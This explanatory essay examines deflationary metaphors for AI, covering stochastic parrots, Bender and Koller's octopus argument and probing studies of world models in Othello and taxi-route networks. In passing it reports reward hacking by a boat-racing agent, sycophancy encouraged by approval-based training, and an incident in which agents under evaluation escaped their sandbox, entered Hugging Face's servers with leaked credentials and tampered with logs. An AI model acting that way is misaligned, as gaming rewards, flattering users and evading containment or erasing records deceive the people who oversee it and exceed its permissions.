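# Deflationary metaphors for AI: stochastic parrots, autocomplete, blurry JPEGs and normal technology

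## How a language model is made, and what the skeptical images are for

Deflationary metaphors for artificial intelligence (AI) describe it as more ordinary than its promoters or alarmists suggest. The best known are the stochastic parrot, which strings words together without understanding them; autocomplete, the phone feature that guesses the next word; the blurry JPEG of the web, a degraded copy of what people have put online; and "normal technology", which spreads through society gradually, as electricity did. They counter older images of AI as a creature that its makers bring to life and then cannot control, such as the golem, a clay servant in Jewish legend; Frankenstein's monster; and the demon that a magician summons.

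The creatures appear in official and expert talk as well as in fiction. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution on who should pay when a robot does harm, began with Frankenstein's monster and the golem of Prague. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, told an audience at MIT in October 2014 that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon". He added that the man with the pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon but turns out to be wrong, according to *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a page from CSER, a Cambridge research center on such risks. In November 2026, Luzzi's *AI's Frankenstein Moment* was still recommending Mary Shelley's novel as a guide to AI.

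The image of AI as a monster rests on an argument that Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who doubts it, set out as six premises in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on Idle Words. The premises are that minds exist, that the brain is ordinary matter, that minds much stronger than the human one are possible, that computers can still get much faster, that a machine mind would run at the speed of electronics, and that it would want to improve itself whatever its goals. The last premise leads to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems better. None of the premises depends on how any actual system works. The parrot, autocomplete and JPEG images are claims about real systems, which on this view are the wrong sort of thing to have goals. "Normal technology" is a claim about how quickly society adopts AI, not about how the systems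 work.

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared humanity to a child frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark said, the light is on and the creature is still there, and those who call it "just a tool" want everybody to go back to sleep. He added that his fear does not depend on whether the systems are really self-aware. Clark has some commercial interest in AI seeming formidable, but his reasoning deserves consideration. Engineers do not design these systems part by part. They set up the right conditions, "grow" a system, and run tests to find out what they have. It is hard to judge whether the result is a creature or only an opaque machine without knowing what the growing consists of.

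### From next-word probabilities to agents

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of a text. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Given "She poured the tea into the", a model might assign 0.60 to "cup", 0.20 to "mug" and 0.05 to "pot", and spread the remaining 0.15 over thousands of other tokens. To produce text, the software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. This draw makes the process stochastic, meaning random.

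Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets the parameters. Engineers collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and have the model assign a probability to each token given the ones before it. Suppose the sentence about the tea continued with "mug". The training program scores the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, here −ln 0.20, or about 1.61, and then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the score. If the probability of "mug" rises to 0.21, the score drops to about 1.56. OpenAI did this over some 300 billion tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, and Meta over more than 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024. Nobody programs in grammar or geography, but training keeps whatever lowers the score. Facts lower it too, since the word after "The capital of Mongolia is" is easier to predict with the fact than without it. People dispute how far that amounts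 to knowledge.

A pretrained model continues documents. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Typically, people first write good answers for the model to imitate. Then they compare pairs of the model's answers, and a separate network is trained to predict which answer they will prefer. Its predictions serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely.

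Post-training has a large effect. OpenAI reported in 2022 that its raters preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the plain GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Post-training can also favor answers that people like to hear. Clark cites a study by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, and participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality. Rewarding a model for human approval is therefore likely to make it somewhat more flattering.

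When a computer can check the result of a task, developers can do without the raters. The model writes, say, sixteen attempts at a mathematics problem, and three of them reach the right answer. The training program raises the probability of the tokens in those three and lowers it for the rest, then moves on to the next problem. For software, automatic tests take the place of the known answer. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published work that applied this method directly to a pretrained model, without first training it to imitate human-written answers. The model's score on a hard American high-school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

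Rewards can produce behavior that designers didn't intend. Clark's favorite example is a program that he and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described in 2016. It had learned a boat-racing video game by reinforcement learning, but it never finished the race. Instead, its boat repeatedly circled through the same high-score barrel, hitting walls and catching fire, because that scored more. Clark sees no difference between the boat and a language model pursuing a muddled reward for being helpful. The comparison works for the reward mechanism but less well for the rest of training, because the boat's program learned only from the score, while a language model is pretrained on a vast amount of human writing before reinforcement learning.

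The last step, turning the model into an agent, is mostly ordinary software. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal someone has set. When the model outputs a command in an agreed format, such as a request to run a set of tests, the surrounding program executes it and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues from there. Fixing a bug might take forty rounds of opening files, changing lines, running tests and reading errors. In each round the model still computes next-token probabilities, but some of the tokens it outputs now have effects outside the text, such as changing a file.

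Little of this was in public use when Emily Bender and her co-authors coined "stochastic parrot" in 2021. Developers could use GPT-3, but it was essentially a pretrained model. Reinforcement learning was already old, and researchers had tried using human ratings to reward language models, mainly for writing summaries. ChatGPT, which made post-training familiar, appeared in November 2022. OpenAI released o1, its first public model built around reinforcement learning on long reasoning, in September 2024, and coding agents became everyday tools for programmers during 2025. An image from 2021 may still fit, but anyone who uses it today is describing a system with several later additions and should explain whether they matter.

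### Three questions to put to an image

A metaphor usually folds several claims into one picture. Three questions separate them:

1. If the image fits, what can AI do, and what is beyond it?
2. If the image fits, does the system have agency, meaning the capacity to pursue goals by its own choice of steps?
3. What observation would count against the image?

An image can be accurate about an AI system's capability and misleading about its agency, or the reverse. Somebody who called the boat program "just code chasing a number" would have been right about the mechanism, and nobody supposes the program had an inner life. But they would have been wrong to relax, because a program without a will can still fail to do the job its makers intended. Musk's image of a magician summoning a demon is a reasonable picture of overconfidence, but it misleads about agency. A demon has a will before anyone summons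 it, whereas an AI system's tendencies come from training that people set up and can change.

The question about observations is there because images imply predictions, sometimes without their users noticing. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, prefers human learning to statistics as a picture of how neural networks learn. If the picture carried over fully, networks should benefit greatly from a curriculum that puts easy material before hard, as pupils do. The writer had not yet seen a convincing demonstration that they do, and kept the metaphor without that inference. It seems right to treat the parrot and its relatives the same way.

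Different images also require different evidence. Experiments on a model can help show whether it copies or understands, but they have little bearing on whether AI is "normal technology", which depends more on how quickly firms adopt it. That description could be right if few firms managed to use a brilliant model, and wrong if every firm adopted a mediocre one within a year.

### What the images do in law and policy

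Lawmakers and judges reason with these metaphors too. In *AI is Like…*, a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas (2023) collected 55 analogies for AI and noted what each one brings to a policymaker's attention. "Demon" suggests a force beyond human understanding or control, while "stochastic parrot" and "autocomplete on steroids" highlight bias, mimicry and fundamental limits. Maas groups the blurry JPEG with the mirror, among objects that reveal the culture they came from. The closest analogy to "normal technology" is AI as just better algorithms, which points officials towards business as usual and existing product rules.

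According to Maas, metaphors influence what inventors build, what scholars study and which problems reach the agenda, well before anyone drafts a statute. In one of his cases, a deflationary image held a field back. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigns attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison of man and machine, and the prevailing view was that computers were only "tools to think with". The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognize the label "AI" until 1987. Maas also cites a 2011 experiment in which a metaphor had a limited effect. People who read about crime as a "beast" favored law-and-order measures, while those who read about it as a "virus" leaned more towards public-health measures, though a majority of the virus group still favored law and order.

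In court, the choice of metaphor can decide who is liable. Artists suing the makers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney called them collage tools that hold compressed copies of the training pictures. The other side compared training to the work of an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting but keeps no part of it, which would make training fair use or put it outside copyright altogether. Chatbots raise a similar question in the United States, where Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may get some of that protection if the chatbot resembles a search engine, but may be liable for its output if it produces new content.

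Agency also matters in law. In 2017 the European Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can count as "simple tools" of a maker or user, and that ordinary liability rules might then fall short. It asked the European Commission to consider eventually creating a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but held that for now a human must be responsible. Calling an AI "only a tool" is therefore partly a position on liability, which may help or hurt a company depending on the case.

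Maas would resist grading the metaphors as true or false. He writes that an analogy "cannot be 'wrong,' only more tenuous", and more or less suitable for a purpose. Yet he also warns that analogies mislead when they attribute characteristics to a technology that it does not have, and that is an error of fact. The collage dispute includes one such factual question, since researchers can investigate whether a model holds copies of its training pictures.

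At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump proposed calling the most advanced AI "super intelligence". Within days, Amber Sinha (2026), an editor at Tech Policy Press, responded in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that alarm about rogue minds and utopian hype both rest on "broken metaphors", which misdirect public concern and the law. Sinha traces the problem to the name "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy chose in a 1955 funding proposal, largely to set the project apart from cybernetics. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026), the linguist who helped coin "stochastic parrot", likewise says the name has been a marketing term since its first use.

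Sinha's sharpest example is "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements. Borrowing a point from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, Sinha objects that the word suggests a mind that normally perceives the truth and has briefly failed to. It is true that a language model produces true and false sentences by the same operation, drawing from next-token probabilities, and this is a good reason to distrust the word. But it does not follow, as Sinha concludes, that the model has no concept of truth. The network that computes the probabilities might or might not represent the difference between true and false sentences, and only examining the network could show which. Sinha's replacement, a "probabilistic text-prediction engine", is also a deflationary image, and it describes pretraining better than it describes what developers have added since.

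Sinha makes the same complaint about the reports of that summer's security incident, in which AI agents under evaluation broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The press wrote of "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue agency". There is more to explain in plain vocabulary here, because by Sinha's own description the agents got past the barriers around their test environment, used leaked credentials to enter live servers and tampered with the logs. Perhaps "rogue" should go, since it suggests a motive, but the creature images and the plain ones would still lead to different accounts of what the agents did.

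## Stochastic parrots: the argument and how the phrase spread

Most of the reasoning behind the phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a paper about what a machine can learn from text alone, published the year before the phrase appeared. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, objected to researchers and journalists who said that BERT, a Google language model, "understood" language (Bender and Koller, 2020). The paper grew out of a long Twitter argument in 2018, sometimes called the Semantics Megathread, and won a prize at its conference, according to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*.

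### Form, meaning and an octopus

Bender and Koller's argument starts by defining form and meaning. The form of language is whatever one can observe of it, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language. They write it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker wants to bring about in a listener by using e. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the wish that somebody open a particular window. To understand an expression is to get from e back to i, which often takes work. Someone who hears that a photographer asked a guest to "do a Napoleon" must think of a hand tucked inside a coat.

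Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. Its training data contain many expressions but none of the communicative intents behind them, so they conclude that it cannot learn which intent goes with which expression. They illustrate this with a story.

Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate, otherwise uninhabited islands. They message each other using telegraphs that earlier visitors left behind, connected by an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O cannot see the islands and starts with no English, but is excellent at spotting statistical patterns. In time, O learns to predict how B will reply to almost anything A types, and notices which words appear in similar contexts. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

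This works for a while, because much of the old conversation was small talk, in which a reply only has to fit what came before. Later, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks how it went. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, but B often typed "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Then an angry bear comes after A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O can't give a useful answer, because that depends on knowing what sticks and bears are. Bender and Koller write that A would discover the deception at this point if the bear hadn't eaten her first.

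They put the bear emergency to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which replied: "You're not going to get away with this!"

O fails because the messages on the cable carried only form. O got as far as the catapult because A assumed that O meant something by its reply, as people who write English usually do, and found a sensible reading for it. On this view, more eavesdropping would not have helped, because people always have new things to talk about and O would need to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

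The paper makes a stricter version of its argument for programming languages, where meaning is easier to define. A program's meaning is the function from its inputs to its outputs. The paper imagines a model that trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but never sees a program run, and is then asked what a given program will output. Bender and Koller admit that the test is "patently unfair", and say that this is their point, since the training data lack what the test requires.

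As predictions about behavior, these have held up poorly. Any current chatbot will give usable advice to someone facing a bear with two sticks, and the better models can often work out what a short program will print. It is less clear whether this refutes the argument, because Bender and Koller left two ways to defend it.

Bender and Koller's 2020 argument defines a language model as a system trained only on string prediction, and they say that a system with other sources of information might learn some meaning. Colleagues had pointed out to them that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the outputs it should give. They accepted that a learner able to recognize and interpret those tests could conceivably learn what Java means, because it would have partial grounding, a connection between the words and the things they are about. Developers now give models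 much more than that. Human raters score a chatbot's answers, and coding models are rewarded based on the results of running their code. The 2020 argument alone therefore doesn't show that such systems lack meaning.

The other way to defend the thesis is to say that the task doesn't require understanding. Bender and Koller considered translation models that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no matched sentences. They wrote that if these models ever translated as well as models trained on matched pairs, that would seem to contradict their thesis, and might mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding after all. The same reply could be made about any task a model masters. It preserves the claim that models can't learn meaning from text alone, but gives up the apparent implication that this limits how well they can perform.

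### The 2021 paper

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* (2021) introduced the parrot metaphor. Emily Bender wrote it with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's AI ethics research team together, and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington. The subtitle's question was timely, as BERT had 340 million parameters in 2019 and Google's Switch-C had about 1.6 trillion by early 2021.

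"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Shortly before this, the paper argues more broadly that a model's text is not based on an intention to communicate, a model of the world, or a picture of what the reader is thinking, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine has no ability to do so.

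"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that the text seems to make sense because readers supply the meaning, as A does with the octopus's messages. Human conversation relies on each side guessing what the other believes and intends. People keep doing this when the other party is absent, as when they read a book by a stranger, and they can't easily stop when the author is a machine. Coherence is therefore "in the eye of the beholder". The paper's example is a GPT-3 session in which researchers typed two questions with answers about a Russian mercenary group, then a third question about its leader. The model supplied a career for him, with dates and commands, then wrote more questions and answers in the same format.

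Salvaggio (2026), an artist and writer who published a line-by-line reading of this passage, notes the easy rebuttal that much of the text on the web consists of people sharing thoughts with others. He replies that the data record the surface of that sharing but not the intent. He finds the claim about the reader's state of mind harder to defend, because an industry now adjusts models to suit an imagined reader, partly through human feedback. That seems right. A model trained on millions of human preferences has received a good deal of information about what readers want, and the reasons given in the 2021 paper do not account for this.

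The metaphor takes up a small part of the paper, which is mostly about harms. The paper's arguments about those harms don't depend on whether a model understands language.

Bender and colleagues first discuss the energy and money that large language models require. They cite an estimate that one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. The design search makes this an extreme case. The researchers who made the estimate put the emissions from an ordinary training run of BERT at roughly those of one passenger's flight across the United States. They estimated that in English-to-German translation, a gain of 0.1 on a standard quality score cost an extra $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues also ask whether people in the Maldives or flood-hit Sudan should bear the climate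 harm from ever larger English models when nobody builds similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that a huge collection of web text isn't necessarily representative, because each stage of selection favors some people over others. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links posted on Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls. Filters can make the imbalance worse. One large dataset excluded any page that contained a word from a list of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex, and this removed pages by gay and transgender writers along with the pornography. The paper recommends collecting only as much text as the budget allows developers to document, but the developers of large models did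 the opposite.

A model trained on such text reproduces its prejudices. It may write "woman doctor", as though doctors were men by default, or link disability with negative words. Its output can then enter the training data of later models.

The last group of harms comes from fluency, and the parrot metaphor helps explain them. Readers take smooth text for the words of somebody who stands behind it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes the case of a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The site's automatic translation gave "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The paper also predicts that people will use models to write term papers and to fill extremist message boards with imaginary sympathizers. It argues that when text comes from a model, no person or organization is accountable for its truth. A footnote adds that one way to tell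 communicative intent from a mere imitation of it is whether the system, or the organization that runs it, is accountable for the truth of the output.

### From a dispute at Google to a word of the year

Newspapers covered the paper three months before its authors presented it. Google had objected to it and wanted it withdrawn or the names of Google staff removed. Gebru resisted, and in early December 2020 she announced that the company had fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 it dismissed Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules on conduct and security. The dispute shows in the published version, which lists Gebru under Black in AI, a group she co-founded, and Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether".

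Bender's list of press coverage of *Stochastic Parrots* begins in December 2020. One of its first entries is an *MIT Technology Review* article whose headline refers to "the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google". The early headlines are mostly about Google, ethics, and race or sex discrimination in AI, and they rarely mention parrots. The phrase became famous after ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022. In November 2023 *The New Yorker* ran a cartoonist's "Is My Toddler a Stochastic Parrot?", and that winter the American Dialect Society named "stochastic parrot" its AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT" and "LLM".

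By then the phrase had become a label for skepticism about chatbots. According to an account quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*, it grew popular among people who wanted to play down what ChatGPT and its rivals could do, and Bender was bemused to see people credit male researchers with coining it. Others took the phrase as an insult. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied in a tweet four days after ChatGPT's release: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." Bender "was not amused", according to a profile excerpted in Language Hat's *Linguist vs Chatbots*, and she later wrote a paper on dehumanization, partly in response to Altman.

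She explained her objection to a group of education researchers in October 2024, in a conversation published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025). She said Altman was making people smaller in order to make his systems look bigger. When people hear a language they know, she argued, they always get form and meaning together, while the model has only form. That is a fair answer to anyone who believes that people are parrots, but Altman's joke can also be read more modestly, as a point about logic that gives no reason to think ChatGPT understands anything. If brains turned out to work partly by predicting what comes next, nobody would conclude that people understand nothing, so saying that a machine "only predicts" can't settle whether it understands.

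### What Bender says now

The interviewers asked Bender to choose between being a pirate queen whose parrot has left her shoulder to spread bad news and a bird expert trying to get an invasive species back into its cage. She chose the pirate queen, but had regrets about the phrase. She thought the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, was a better source for the metaphor than the noun, because real parrots surely have inner lives. She also thought the phrase, which was meant to describe software, became dehumanizing when people used it for one another. One of the researchers asked whether a parrot can say anything new. Bender replied that the word "stochastic" accounts for this, since the model repeats things in randomized form rather than word for word.

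She acknowledged what the 2021 paper had missed. In late 2020, people mainly used language models as parts of other systems. A transcription program, for example, would turn sound into several candidate sentences and use a language model to choose the most plausible. The authors thought they were "on thin ice" when they wrote about machines that produce text for people to read, because they doubted that anyone would want much of it. They also didn't discuss how writers' and artists' work was taken without permission, or how the low-paid workers who label data were treated.

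Bender's view of the systems has not softened. In a November 12 lecture at Harvey Mudd College, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that one might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. In 2025 she debated the question "Do chatbots really understand?" with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who had led a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* describes the event. The same year, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna published a book, *The AI Con*.

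Much of Bender's recent work concerns vocabulary. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Nanna Inie, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, argue that a chatbot does not answer questions, make mistakes or make things up, because each of these phrases credits it with a mind. They borrow a rule from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that programmers gave parts of their programs flattering names. Someone who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs proof. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead, then seeing whether anybody could be convinced that it does some part of understanding. Bender and Inie would have people say what a system is "good for", not what it is "good at", and name the person who uses it. In a follow-up that June, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026),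 they admit that the alternatives can be clunky, but suggest that this may not be a bad thing if it makes people stop and think.

This is a good habit for writers. But under McDermott's rule, if G0034 did enough, one could start calling it understanding. Bender and Inie, by contrast, write that even "the most flawless execution" of a task associated with intelligence would not make a system intelligent. They may be right about the word "intelligent", but their position means that no test score could change their minds, and they don't say what else could.

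Bender has also moved from describing the systems towards refusing them. In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) called chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and proposed that anybody who describes their own work as AI should have to show that it isn't slop. Her objection there is to the category of AI itself. She makes the same point in her encyclopedia article by listing things sold as AI that she regards as unrelated, among them protein-structure prediction, chess programs, translation and face matching. That August, Bender (2026) announced a newsletter about leaving the "uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance. Gebru, who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, has stayed with the older themes of cost and power. In November 2026 she talked on a podcast about the environmental damage from data centers, which she considers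 largely unnecessary (Duran, 2026, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*).

In June 2026, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum interviewed Bender about stochastic parrots again, under a headline about setting the record straight. Five years on, the phrase still needed clarifying, partly because it combines two claims of very different strength.

### A weak claim and a strong one

There is good evidence for the weak claim, that fluency is no proof of understanding. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of whether it could follow an argument. Researchers then added altered versions of the questions, each with one part negated, so that certain words no longer predicted the right answer, and BERT's score fell to chance. On another test, of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT had relied on the two sentences sharing words. When researchers wrote examples in which shared words were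 misleading, it scored well below chance. Bender and Koller cite both studies, along with the attachments people formed in the 1960s to ELIZA, a simple program that turned their own remarks into questions. BERT is long out of date, but a good score from any model is weak evidence of understanding until researchers have ruled out such shortcuts.

The strong claim is that language models understand nothing, work without any reference to meaning, and have no model of the world behind their text. Failed tests can't establish this, however many there are, because a system may understand some things and give plausible answers about others without understanding them, as students do. The strong claim therefore needs the theoretical argument, which assumes that nobody can learn a relation between two things from only one of them.

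The premise is more plausible for some parts of meaning than for others. Imagine a codebreaker with thousands of railway timetables in an unknown script. By comparing the times, the codebreaker could work out which stops are neighbors, which lines cross and where the fast trains run, and could draw a decent map of the network. But the codebreaker could not learn from the timetables that the marks stand for stations, or what a train is. A language model could similarly learn how things in the world are related, because the people who wrote its training text were in contact with the world, and the world shaped what they wrote. It could do this without learning what the words refer to. Bender and Koller accept that what the octopus learns is a reflection of A's and B's intents. Their argument gives some reason to doubt that the octopus knows what "coconut" refers to, but much less reason to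 think that it has no picture of how coconuts, ropes and catapults fit together. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" denies that language models have either reference or a model of the world in one sentence, although researchers can test the second claim by experiment.

Tools also complicate the question of reference. Salvaggio considers a chatbot that can look up whether a train has left. He thinks this changes little about meaning, since the train's status reaches the model as more text. But a passenger also reads it as text on the departure board. In both cases the text changes because the train has left, and the answer changes with it. That looks like at least a thin form of grounding, which the octopus did not have.

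The weak claim sets no limit on what models can do. It implies that people should check the output and design better tests, which is good advice about a system of any strength. The strong claim did once imply a limit, at tasks about as hard as the coconut catapult, and models have since passed it. Its defenders can still hold that a machine may do all these things without understanding any of them. That position is consistent, but it is compatible with anything a model might do, so it doesn't help anyone predict which jobs or dangers to expect.

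The Magic 8 Ball comparison is wrong about capability. A model's answer depends on the question, unlike the toy's. If a model answers a question correctly 95 times out of 100, its accuracy is not luck, even though each answer is drawn at random. Bender has a point about pretraining, which rewards likely text whether or not it is true. But likely text is often true, and later training on problems with checkable answers rewards correctness directly.

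The parrot metaphor implies less about agency than people tend to think. If a language model has no communicative intent, nobody inside the machine is trying to tell the reader anything, and responsibility for the text stays with the company that built the system and whoever uses it. That conclusion is sound, and one could reach it without any theory of meaning. But a system without communicative intent can still pursue a goal, as the boat program that circled for points did. Bender and Inie's advice to name the human user works well for a sentence such as "she used a chatbot to summarize the report". It works less well for the agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers, because nobody was using them to do that, although OpenAI was still answerable for running them.

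The octopus story already separates meaning from agency. O does not know what any English word refers to, but it gets lonely, forms a plan, cuts the cable and impersonates B. When the bear comes, A asks O for help, thinking it is B.

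## Whether models represent meaning and the world

The strong version of the parrot claim is that a language model has no model of the world behind its text. Researchers can investigate this directly, because they can record every number the model computes and change any of them as it runs.

People use "world model" loosely, so *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a stricter definition. Its example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner by turning camera images of a living room into motor commands. The network has a world model if it computes something like a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it and bases the motor commands on that plan. The plan must also not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task. An experimenter therefore has to show both that the state of the world can be read from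 the network's internal numbers and that the network uses this information.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change color. Who owns a square can therefore depend on many earlier moves.

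Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-type network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random but legal Othello, only to predict the next move. It received each game as a list of up to 60 tokens, one for each square where a disc was placed. It got no picture of the board, no colors, no rules and no information about which squares are next to each other. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate on games it had not seen was 0.02%, so memory of whole games can't explain the result.

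Li and colleagues then used a probe, a small separate program trained to read some fact off a network's internal numbers. Othello-GPT turns each move into a list of 512 numbers, its activations, and revises the list in eight layers. They recorded the activations at each layer for a large number of positions. They knew the true board for each position, since a simple program can work it out from the moves. They trained the probe on four-fifths of these records to say whether each square was empty, black or white, and tested it on the rest.

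A probe that could only take weighted sums of Othello-GPT's activations misclassified more than 20% of the board's squares. A slightly more powerful probe, with two layers of its own, misclassified only 1.7% when applied to the network's seventh layer. A powerful probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves in the activations, so Li and colleagues also tested it on an untrained copy of the network, where it misclassified about 26%. The difference in error must come from what Othello-GPT had learned.

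The simpler probe had failed partly because it was trained to distinguish black discs from white ones. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the same network and found that weighted sums were enough if the probe was trained to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. That makes sense because the network has to predict moves for whichever player is next.

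However, a probe can find information in a network that does not affect its output. To test whether Othello-GPT used its internal board, Li and colleagues altered it. For example, to change square E6 from white to black, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read E6 as black and the rest of the board as before, then let the calculation continue. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer, because those layers also draw on the earlier moves and tended to undo the change. They then compared the moves the network favored with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed.

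Without the edit, the network was still predicting moves for the old board and made an average of 2.68 errors per position. The edit reduced this to 0.12. Li and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network isn't using a list of memorized patterns, which would not cover impossible positions.

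In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout from the models with up to 99% accuracy, without using labeled examples.

Othello is a favorable case for learning a model of the world because the board has only 64 squares, the rules are few, and random play covers a wide range of positions. Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 110,000 games by human experts, and its top prediction was an illegal move about 5% of the time.

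### Taxi rides and a map of Manhattan

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of compass moves such as N or NW. They took the pickup and dropoff points from city records and generated routes on the real street map of 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes, another from nearly shortest routes and a third from random wandering. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, and almost every turn that any of the three predicted was legal.

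Legal moves in a game are weaker evidence that a model represents the board than they seem. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game of Connect 4 on a board with 1,000 rows and seven columns, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

So Vafa and colleagues devised a harder test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the taxi has the same destination, the same onward routes should be possible from both. A perfect map scores 1 on this test. The network trained on wandering routes scored 0.50, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05. When the researchers drew the map implied by the wandering network's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Occasional errors could not account for this, because corrupting genuine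 routes at the same error rate produced a much cleaner map. The researchers also tested detours by replacing some turns with the legal turn that the shortest-route network rated least likely. Replacing 1% of turns cut its share of valid trips from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%.

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the wandering network and reached a different conclusion about it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activations correctly at least nine times in ten. They then edited the activations so that the network represented the taxi at a different intersection, one move from the destination. The network chose the right final move in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% when the edit was towards a random intersection and none without an edit. The network also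 encoded the direction of the destination. When they disabled this encoding, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

The drawn map looked so bad because the network, though it has a good map, sometimes loses track of its position. It has to fit the patterns for thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations, so the patterns overlap. On long rides that are still far from their destination, which training almost never included, the signal for the true position gets weaker, and the pattern for another intersection can overpower it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal throughout, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

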